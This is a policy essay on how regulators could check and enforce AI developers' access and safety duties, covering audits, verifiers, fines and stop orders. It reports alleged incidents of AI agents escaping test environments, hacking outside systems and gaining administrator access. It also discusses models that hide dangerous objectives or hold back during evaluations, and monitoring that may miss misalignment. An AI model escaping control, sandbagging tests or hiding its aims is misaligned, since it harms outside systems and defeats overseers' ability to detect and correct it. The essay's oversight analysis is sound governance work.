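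## How a regulator could check compliance

To enforce an access duty, a regulator has to find out whom a developer gave access to and why. Most of the evidence is in the developer's files, and US law so far sets very few requirements for what those files must contain.

### What a developer's records can show

If a security firm applied to use a model with dangerous hacking abilities, a careful developer would keep four kinds of records about that firm and other applicants.

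| Record | What an inspector can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Who applied, what they submitted, who approved them and on what grounds | Whether a good forgery was genuine, or the stated purpose true |
| Use | Which account used which version of the model, when, and for what requests | Who was at the keyboard, and what they did with the answers |
| Refusals | Whom the developer turned away, and the reason it wrote down | Whether that was the real reason, and who never bothered to apply |
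| Removals | When the developer closed an account, and what prompted it | Misuse that nobody noticed |

An inspector can use these records to settle factual questions about access fairly well, such as whether an employee approved a reseller on March 3 without asking for its accreditation. The inspector can't tell from logs how dangerous that approval was, or whether the developer's vetting rule was strict enough, because the answers depend on what people might do with the model.

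An auditor also can't check records that the company has deleted. Anthropic keeps Mythos records for 30 days by default, so an auditor who came once a year might see only one month of use out of twelve. An access law could reasonably require several years' retention for decisions about who gets access, as banking law does for customers' details, and a much shorter period for the content of users' requests, which takes more storage and is more private.

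A company could also edit its records before an inspection. The regulator could guard against this at little expense by requiring the company to compute a cryptographic hash of each day's log and send it in that evening. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character of the log. The regulator learns nothing about the customers from it, but an inspector who later asks for the log of March 3 can recompute the hash and compare it with the one the company sent. This would expose later edits, but not entries that were false when an employee typed them.

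### Yearly audits of a company's own rules

Illinois will be the first state to require audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, according to Wilson Sonsini. Developers will have to publish the audit reports with redactions. DLA Piper (2026) considers the law very similar to California's and New York's apart from the audits.

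Section 4 of the July FRONTIER text, from the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a large developer to hire a third party every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The auditor would get timely access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the job, although the developer could insist that the auditor read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor's report would state whether the developer had "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations.

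An auditor who has to use judgement on each file can't read them all. Suppose a developer has approved 2,000 organisations, about as many as Daybreak has, and the auditor picks files at random.

| Improper approvals among the 2,000 | Chance of finding at least one in 100 files | Chance of finding at least one in 600 files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 97% |
| 100 | Over 99% | Almost certain |

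A small audit would catch a developer that routinely skips its checks, but would probably miss a single reseller that a sales team let through to close a deal. Software can help by searching every file for missing documents, and the auditor can concentrate on resellers and large accounts. Files that look complete even though the reviewer ignored an obvious warning are still hard to find.

These audits also share the main weakness of the framework laws, since an auditor would have nothing to report about a developer that never promised to vet anyone.

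The bill also oddly restricts who sees the results. The developer would send a redacted copy of the audit report to the US Attorney General, who would have to bring any federal case. The Attorney General could not get the full version even on request, at least until there was a lawsuit in which to demand more. A separate clause on redactions would give the full version to the Under Secretary for AI Security. The sponsors could fix this by giving both officials the full report, as section 5 of the bill does for a different kind of check.

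### Judging whether the rules are good enough

Section 5 applies only to "very large" developers, which over three years have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to judge whether the developer's framework, practices and safeguards are adequate. The verifier could therefore object if a developer offered a dangerous model to anyone who could pay, even if the developer had never promised to restrict access.

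To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan would set out its methods and benchmarks, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe corrections, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The bill tells the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing where verifiers get their money, but it does not define independence in detail. A verifier would lose its licence if it lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or let its methods become obsolete.

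The verifier would be entitled to unredacted records, and the developer could impose only narrowly tailored security conditions. If the developer restricted what the verifier could see, the report would have to describe the restriction. That would have been useful after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI could redact what its outside investigators wrote.

Verifiers would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at least every six months. Both would receive the report at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over a draft that officials had never seen. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the fixes were adequate. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to report that within seven days of reaching that conclusion. If the verifier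 found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. These deadlines are short enough to matter for a hosted model, but even three days is too long for a model whose weights have been published.

The verifier's main question is much harder than the auditor's. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A verifier assessing customer vetting would have to estimate how many dangerous applicants it stops, how many of those would have caused a catastrophe, and how much legitimate work it prevents. Nobody has good figures for any of these. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree, and a judge would have trouble deciding which was wrong.

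The bill gives verifiers mixed incentives. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. That would encourage it to be strict, or at least to list every weakness it can think of. But victims of a disaster could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that killed or seriously injured someone, so a verifier that was merely careless would risk little beyond its licence.

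### The auditors due by December 31

Six developers promised the White House in September's accord that they would hire outside auditors well before any of these laws would require them to. A new body called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, has since set a date for doing so.

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 without saying what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until mid-February, to work out how the government should handle the technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force also asked the president's science advisers to study AI risks, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects. The force did not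 discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Nothing published so far gives the SI Force authority to punish a company that misses the December 31 deadline. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) quotes a French lawyer, Eric Barbry, asking who would punish companies that failed to comply and pointing out that an audit does not stop incidents from happening. He also thought that companies could not simply ignore such promises while calls for regulation were growing. That seems right, since a company that had not hired an auditor by January would find it awkward to explain why to a new Congress.

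The auditors' task is narrow. Under the accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), they assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Those controls concern models' abilities and alignment in areas such as hacking and biological threats, and whether models break into other systems. An auditor could assess all of them without reviewing any applications for access. The companies' minimum standards for the controls are also due a month after the auditors start, so until then an auditor may have no fixed standard to apply.

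### What European officials can demand

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that gives false answers or refuses access risks a fine. American officials had no comparable general power when they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June.

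These powers suit some access questions better than others. Officials can evaluate a model to learn what a vetted customer could do with a less restricted version, but not whether the developer vetted anyone. To check the vetting, they need the application files, and they would have to explain how the files bear on the developer's duty to reduce systemic risk. That is easy if the developer lists customer vetting among its safeguards. A developer that relies on other safeguards could object that the files are irrelevant.

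The Commission also has to know which records to ask for. An official who requests "all records of vetting decisions for this model since June" will learn much more than one who asks the company to describe its approach to vetting.

### Incident reports and employees

Officials could use incident reports to decide where to look. The Illinois law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Democrats. The July FRONTIER text sets the same two deadlines. In October the SI Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Stan reports that Emil Michael, one of those leaders, will build a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

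The federal definition of an incident leaves out most unauthorised use of hosted models, so a developer need not report a vetted customer who resells access unless serious harm follows. An access law would need its own category of incident, such as "use of a restricted model by a person the developer has not approved". The category should probably exclude trivial cases, like a colleague borrowing a login for an afternoon, or officials would receive more reports than they could handle.

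Companies can report only the problems they notice, and they may dispute whether a problem has to be reported. Often only an employee knows that managers told reviewers to stop checking references. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections among the Illinois law's features. California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who saw a colleague approve a reseller without proper checks might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The FRONTIER bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions no protection against retaliation.

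It would make sense for whistleblower protections to cover everyone who handles access applications, including contractors. Employees can be mistaken or have grudges, so a tip is a reason to pull particular files, not proof of a breach. Even so, one good tip would lead the regulator to the improper reseller that a random sample of 100 files has a 95% chance of missing.

### Applying under a false name

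A regulator can also test a developer's checks by trying to get past them, as researchers did in the shell-company experiment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested controls on radioactive material this way in 2007, when it invented two companies and applied for licences to buy some. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission mailed one company a licence within 28 days. The investigators then forged copies that left out the licence's limit on quantity, and two suppliers agreed to sell to them. The investigators withdrew the other company's application, to the state of Maryland, because officials there wanted to visit its premises.

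In the exercise, paperwork alone didn't stop a fake company, but a site visit probably would have. An AI regulator could similarly apply to a developer for access using a forged accreditation, through a newly registered shell company or from a reseller's account, and see which applications succeeded. Few other methods test whether the checks work, rather than whether staff carried them out.

The same method can detect unjustified refusals. Investigators could submit two applications with equivalent qualifications, one from a large American firm and one from a small foreign laboratory, and compare the answers over many pairs. Housing officials in the United States have long used paired testers to find discrimination. These comparisons would give better evidence than the reasons a developer writes in its own files.

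If a regulator tests a developer's screening with fake applicants, a rejection proves less than an acceptance. Even if the developer rejects 30 out of 30, the true success rate for applicants like them could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Foreign intelligence services can also prepare better forgeries than most regulators would. The law would have to authorise the tests, because investigators would be lying on application forms and breaching the developer's terms.

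These checks don't help much once a customer has the model's answers or weights. A tester can't find out whether a genuine client passed those answers to somebody else, and after a developer publishes weights there are no applications to test and no logs of use.

### What tests of a model cannot establish

Some access practices depend on what a model can do. A developer might test a less restricted version of a model to find out whether it is safe to offer to defenders, and a regulator will want to check the developer's conclusion. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such a check is often impossible with present methods.

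Seth and Sankarapu's argument is mostly about claims that a model lacks something, such as a dangerous capability or objective. Evaluators usually give a model tasks and examine its answers. If it writes a working exploit, they know it can, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because they may have asked badly or the model may have recognised the test and held back. A model that hides a dangerous objective during testing produces the same answers as one that has no such objective, so better questions may not help. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders can't reproduce the check or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim, though the claim may still be true.

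One paper compared the evidence that seven laws and guidelines accept with the access that outside evaluators can routinely get, and found that none matched throughout. It put California's SB 53 in the worst category and the EU's Article 55 in the middle one. The ratings involve a lot of judgement, since a company can comply with SB 53 without proving anything about hidden objectives. But they show a real problem for a regulator who hopes to judge safety from a test report.

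Examining a model's internals might eventually help a regulator check compliance. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple detectors, trained on a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The experimenters had access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators generally don't get under current laws. Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods are not mature enough to suffice alone, and that ordinary testing is often adequate for narrower claims, such as how a model performs on a defined task.

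METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend) was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

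METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong reason to give auditors unredacted records. A favourable verdict that relies on the limits of today's models also stops applying when the developer trains a better one.

METR was judging the models' own behaviour, not Anthropic's choice of customers, so its doubts don't apply to every access practice. An auditor can establish in an afternoon whether Anthropic checked a customer's identity. But whether Anthropic was right to offer that customer the model at all is the kind of judgement on which METR could offer only a best guess. If a law requires a yes or no on both questions, the answer to the second will be unreliable. It would be better to have verifiers state how confident they are and what evidence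 would change their minds.

### Who does the checking, and who pays

There may not be enough qualified auditors. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, CCIA, a technology trade group, objects that no credible system of independent AI auditors exists yet. The concern is reasonable, though CCIA's members would rather not have the audits. Seth and Sankarapu list only four main outside evaluators of frontier models, one of them the UK government's AI Security Institute. The six companies in the White House accord gave themselves 28 days to find auditors, partly from the same pool.

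To allow for a shortage of verifiers, Section 5 of the FRONTIER bill would require developers to hire one only a year after the Under Secretary first licensed a verifier with spare capacity. If no applicant met the standard, the duty would never begin. Illinois set a fixed date instead, so some developers may end up hiring whoever is available.

The shortage of specialists is less serious for access records. An ordinary security auditor, the kind who already inspects cloud companies' login systems, can check whether 2,000 files contain an identity document. Legislators could start those audits almost immediately and leave the specialists to judge models and safeguards.

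Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid, because under both Illinois law and the FRONTIER bill the developer chooses and pays its verifier. There are only a handful of very large developers, so a verifier might get most of its income from one or two of them. The bill would have the GAO report every year on whether verifiers were really independent, which would at least give Congress some warning.

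There is good evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this for a random group among 473 factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it is hard to separate their effects. Judgements about AI risk also can't be checked the way pollution readings can, by repeating the measurement with the right instrument.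 Still, a regulator could use much the same system to audit access records by collecting a fee from each developer, assigning the auditors itself and having a second firm reread some of the files.

### Trade secrets and users' privacy

A developer has legitimate reasons to limit what information leaves its premises. Its vetting rules would help fraudsters, and its test results might show rivals how it trains models. On-premises inspection addresses much of this problem. Publishing a redacted version of the full report does too, provided that someone can challenge excessive redactions. Under section 5 of the FRONTIER bill, the Attorney General or a participating state could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide. Section 4 has no such procedure for the yearly audits.

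Users have more to lose, and they are not party to these arrangements. A log of requests to a hacking model may reveal a hospital's unpatched flaws, and a log from a general chatbot may reveal someone's illness. Most access checks don't require this information. An auditor can use account numbers without names to confirm that each account passed its identity check. The auditor can also have the developer's computers count how many accounts exceeded a limit, without reading any conversations. If an account looks suspicious, the auditor can ask to read its requests, and the developer should record who read them and why.

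A US regulator that wants customer records must also comply with the Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because an owner who refused could be arrested without first having a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand. The justices did not object to making hotels keep the registers. An access law could therefore require detailed customer records and still survive, as long as a developer could contest a demand for them before facing a penalty.

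## Penalties, lawsuits and the power to stop a release

A regulator that can prove a breach can ask a court to fine the developer or order it to change its practices. Some bills would also let officials stop a release before anyone has broken a rule. American legislators have so far relied mostly on fines, which are tiny compared with what the largest developers earn.

### What a 30-day breach would cost

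Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion promises in its framework to vet every organisation before giving it access to a model with dangerous hacking abilities. A sales manager then gives a reseller access without vetting it, and the account stays open for 30 days.

California's SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, the maximum is also $1 million, but each day on which a violation continues counts as a separate violation. The EU's AI Act allows up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (The €15 million matters only for developers with a turnover below €500 million.)

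| Law | Maximum fine for the 30 days | Share of annual turnover | Time the developer takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.006% | 32 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | $30 million | 0.06% | 5 hours |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |

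The state figures are calculated as if the whole episode were one violation. Illinois built its SB 315 around the same kinds of duties, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A state fine would have to be hundreds of times larger than California's to look serious to a company of this size.

Whether a fine deters a company depends on what the company gains from the breach and how likely it is to be fined. If the reseller's business is worth $20 million in profit, the breach is profitable despite California's fine, even if the regulator is certain to find out. Under the FRONTIER text, the breach becomes unprofitable only if the chance of a full fine is above two-thirds ($20 million divided by $30 million). Under the EU maximum, a chance of about 1.3% is enough. An auditor who reads 100 of 2,000 files has a 5% chance of picking the reseller's, which makes the expected fine $1.5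 million under FRONTIER and $75 million under the AI Act.

The comparison slightly overstates the fines likely under the AI Act, because the Commission must keep a fine proportionate to the gravity and length of the breach. The fine for one unvetted reseller would probably be far below the maximum. But even a fiftieth of the maximum would equal the largest fine available under the FRONTIER text.

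Developers have reasons other than fines to keep their promises, such as their reputation with customers and the cost of being investigated. Very large fines would also give them more reason to reject applicants they are unsure about, unless the law penalised unjustified refusals too.

### One violation or thousands

The number of violations can matter more than the penalty for each one. Suppose the developer skipped its promised vetting for 200 customers instead of one, again for 30 days. SB 53 leaves open what counts as a single violation. The maximum penalty is still $1 million if the violation is the decision to skip vetting, but it is $200 million if each unvetted customer counts as a violation.

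Under the FRONTIER text, a government lawyer could multiply 200 customers by 30 days and ask for $6 billion. The developer would answer that it made one bad decision on one day and that nothing "continued" after it opened the accounts, so the maximum is $1 million. A judge would have to choose one of these readings, or one in between, with little guidance from the bill.

California's general consumer law suggests that small penalties per violation can add up to very large totals in court. The law allows up to $2,500 per violation. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at only $1,250 per violation but counted well over 200,000 violations, based largely on how many misleading materials the company had circulated.

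The Constitution's ban on excessive fines puts some limit on the total, since a penalty can't be grossly disproportionate to the offence. But companies and regulators would both be better off if the statute defined what counts as one violation. It could provide, for example, that each customer admitted without the required check is a separate violation, which continues until the developer completes the check or closes the account.

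### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The case is about how OpenAI contained its own experimental models, not how it gave customers access. But deciding to run a model internally, with its safeguards removed and a route to the internet, is also an access decision. The case is the most important test yet of whether a state can enforce an AI company's safety promises.

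The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July. It also alleges that OpenAI had deliberately left out or removed the protections it puts on public models, and had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents were already getting out. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

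The state also alleges similar attacks on databases of widely used code, public information websites, and foreign government databases that hold health information. Agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The complaint's caption cites two older laws, not SB 53. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The second is public nuisance law, which lets the state act against something that harms or endangers a whole community.

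SB 53 could still be part of the case even though the complaint's title doesn't mention it, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over conduct that another law makes unlawful. A prosecutor might still prefer the older laws, because SB 53's penalty for breaking a published framework is at most $1 million per violation. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can ask for many small penalties and an injunction, and under nuisance law it can ask for "abatement", an order to remove the danger. The complaint's title lists all three remedies.

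OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". No court has ruled on the allegations. In its defense, OpenAI can point out that courts often treat general assurances such as "robust monitoring" as promotion that nobody could reasonably rely on, and that it was not selling the experimental models. It can also point out that a nuisance claim over software testing is new. The state can respond that it doesn't need to prove that any customer lost money, only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public.

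Florida, like California, is trying to use older laws against AI companies. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT's users, under its deceptive-practices and nuisance laws, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable, which may worry an executive more than a fine that is tiny relative to the company's revenue. After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

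A deception claim works reasonably well against a company that advertises a precaution and doesn't take it. If a developer announced that only vetted organisations could use its hacking model and then sold access to anyone, a state could sue on much the same theory as California's. The theory is much weaker against a developer that never promised anything, so, like the framework laws, it perversely favours developers that promise less. Nuisance law doesn't depend on a promise, but a court would have to decide, without a code or standard to guide it, what a careful developer should have done.

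General law also does little to help the state find out what happened. The attorney general complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information, and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. A statute requiring developers to keep and hand over specific records would have left less to dispute, although a determined company can contest almost any demand.

These cases can take a long time. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000. The case ended up resting on public nuisance, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. An injunction can come sooner, but as in *LabMD*, a court can't enforce an order to be reasonable.

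California may already have a better tool. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico story, reports that when Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. A signed commitment is easier to enforce than an advertisement. But Bonta could get one only because OpenAI needed his approval, and the agreement binds only OpenAI.

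### Reported investigations in Europe

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on December 4. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked the companies how they contain and test their models.

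The Commission has been able to fine these companies only since August, so the investigations would be an early test of that power. The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act exempts some research and development done before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers the testing. If they are right, the largest fine in the table above would not apply to the incidents that have alarmed people most, and Europe would have the same gap in its law on internal use that California is trying to fill with nuisance law.

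An investigation could still lead to changes without a fine. Both companies signed the EU's code of practice, so officials can ask them to explain any departure from it, and the threat of losing 3% of turnover should give them a stronger reason to comply than a state penalty does.

### Approval, testing or a stop order

Fines come after a dangerous release. To prevent one, legislators can require the government's approval first, require testing first but let the developer decide whether to release, or let the developer proceed unless officials step in.

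Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The act would require approval. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress failed on social media by letting companies regulate themselves, and he called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas.

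Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act takes the testing approach. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* says developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it. The government could not block the release or make the developer fix anything. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* adds that the agency would receive the model's weights and that the bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. It also says a company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. The invented developer would pay at least $3 million for 30 days, which is about half an hour's revenue.

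The FRONTIER Act and a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress both provide for emergency stops. All these approaches differ most clearly when officials are slow.

| Approach | What officials must do to stop a release | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Withhold approval | The model stays unreleased |
| Secure AI Act | They cannot stop it under this bill | The developer releases it after 21 days |
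| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Determine that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | The developer releases it |
| Anthropic's draft | Persuade a federal judge that there is such a risk | The developer releases it |

OpenAI's proposed federal framework resembles Warner's bill in this respect. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the framework would make a government evaluation compulsory but let developers release their models if the evaluators missed a deadline. The evaluators could not block a release even if they finished on time. Their evaluation can still be useful if another official has the power to act on the results. Without such an official, a developer could hand over a model on day 1, learn on day 20 that the agency considers it dangerous, and release it on day 22.

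Two bills with similar aims met objections in the Senate in the autumn. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that John Kennedy, a Republican, asked for unanimous consent in September to advance his AI Emergency Button Act but didn't get it. A Republican objection then stopped an AI safety bill from Warner, who will keep pushing for it, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). A request for unanimous consent fails if a single senator objects, so a failed request is poor evidence of how a majority would vote.

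### Forty-five days without a judge

Section 8 of the July FRONTIER text contains the most detailed stop power in the bills. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that is already present or impending.

The secretary could restrict access to a model without shutting it down. An order could apply to "particular persons or categories of persons", particular uses or particular channels of access, and it could depend on whether the developer had certain safeguards in place. If criminals were abusing a hosted hacking model, for example, the secretary could close it to unvetted customers and let hospitals keep using it. Section 8 would give officials a direct power over access that the rest of the bill does not.

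The process would start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination of risk. Before issuing the order, the secretary would normally have to warn the developer and let it fix the problem, but could skip the warning if there was no time.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
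| 40 | Last day for the secretary to decide, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the secretary has issued a final order |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the secretary must show "adequate evidence" for the order and let the developer see the information behind it. But the secretary, or an officer the secretary picks, also decides the case. The secretary can renew a final order for 90 days at a time, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that point.

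A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which must set a timetable within 10 days. The court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so the judge would not decide afresh whether the model is dangerous. No court can review a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one, except to hear constitutional claims.

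This last rule leaves a serious gap, because a secretary could block a model for 45 days, let the order lapse, and never have to defend it in court. Commerce's export controls on Anthropic in June lasted 18 days, so a single provisional order could have covered the entire period. The bill does improve on the June controls in other ways. The secretary would have to state the basis for the order, describe any correction that would end it, and send Congress a copy within three days. The secretary could issue a second provisional order only if the facts were materially different.

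Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official used that ground for an informal request or an export letter. This exclusivity clause would discourage improvised controls, but an official could still avoid section 8 by citing a different ground, such as foreign military intelligence, which is one of the reasons Commerce gave in June.

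The penalties for disobeying an order are much heavier than those elsewhere in the bill. The fine is up to $10 million per day, or up to $300 million for the hypothetical developer's 30 days, and anyone who wilfully disobeys faces up to 10 years in prison. The threat of prison seems more likely than the fine to get an executive's attention.

The bill has very little between these penalties and its ordinary fines. Section 5 fines a very large developer that fails to hire a verifier, denies it access or misses a report, but not one that ignores the verifier's advice. If a verifier found a developer's vetting inadequate, the developer could reply on time that it planned to do almost nothing, and it would not be fined. The Under Secretary's regulations might make some corrections compulsory, though the list of fined breaches doesn't mention those regulations. Otherwise the government would have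 to wait until the danger was both imminent and catastrophic. *Congress moves at tech pace* makes a similar criticism, that officials would see a lot but could "only act on large events".

### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's plan

Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to get a court order before halting a model. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), relaying Politico's report on the leaked text, describes harm thresholds almost the same as FRONTIER's. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom developers could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. The department could then seek the order from a federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

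Requiring the government to convince a judge first protects against a hostile or careless administration, and the events of June help explain why Anthropic wanted that requirement. With a hosted model, the delay might allow a few more days of misuse, though the developer may well cooperate in the meantime. A few days is too long if the developer plans to publish the model's weights tomorrow. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency, so a bill that follows Anthropic's approach would need to allow such orders and let the judge act on incomplete evidence.

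The 72-hour reporting period also starts only when the assessment ends, so an evaluator who noticed a danger in the first week of a two-month assessment would have no deadline for reporting it until the assessment was over. It would be better to start the clock when the verifier determines that the risk exists, as the FRONTIER text does.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed broader rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Amodei also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would limit internal access, since a company's own researchers couldn't use their best model for a time. It could prevent harm that controls on customers can't, because a model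 can escape from the company even if it is never released.

Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The complaint has some merit, because large developers can absorb a 90-day wait more easily than small ones. But a wait that applies only to much stronger models would mostly affect the few companies able to build them, including Amodei's.

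### Delay, favouritism and mistakes that nobody can undo

Requiring officials to approve each model before release is the safest approach if they are competent, but the most harmful if they are slow. Users would wait for every model, including harmless ones, and people who wanted a powerful model sooner could download a Chinese one. An office with too few staff would either approve models it hadn't understood or delay releases across the industry.

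The argument for making developers wait depends heavily on whether they can reverse the release. Suppose a month's review of a model costs its users $50 million in lost benefits, and the worst plausible misuse would do $1 billion of damage. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't recall them, so the review is worthwhile if it prevents that damage in more than one release out of 20. If the developer hosts the model and can cut off the misuse after $100 million of damage, the review has to prevent that damage in more than one release out of two. Nobody knows the real figures, but a review of a release that can't be undone may be justified even if it prevents damage only a tenth as often.

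This suggests that if the law requires approval at all, it should do so only for steps like publishing the weights of a frontier model, and rely on stop orders for hosted services. Unfortunately, the First Amendment objection is strongest against requiring a licence to publish.

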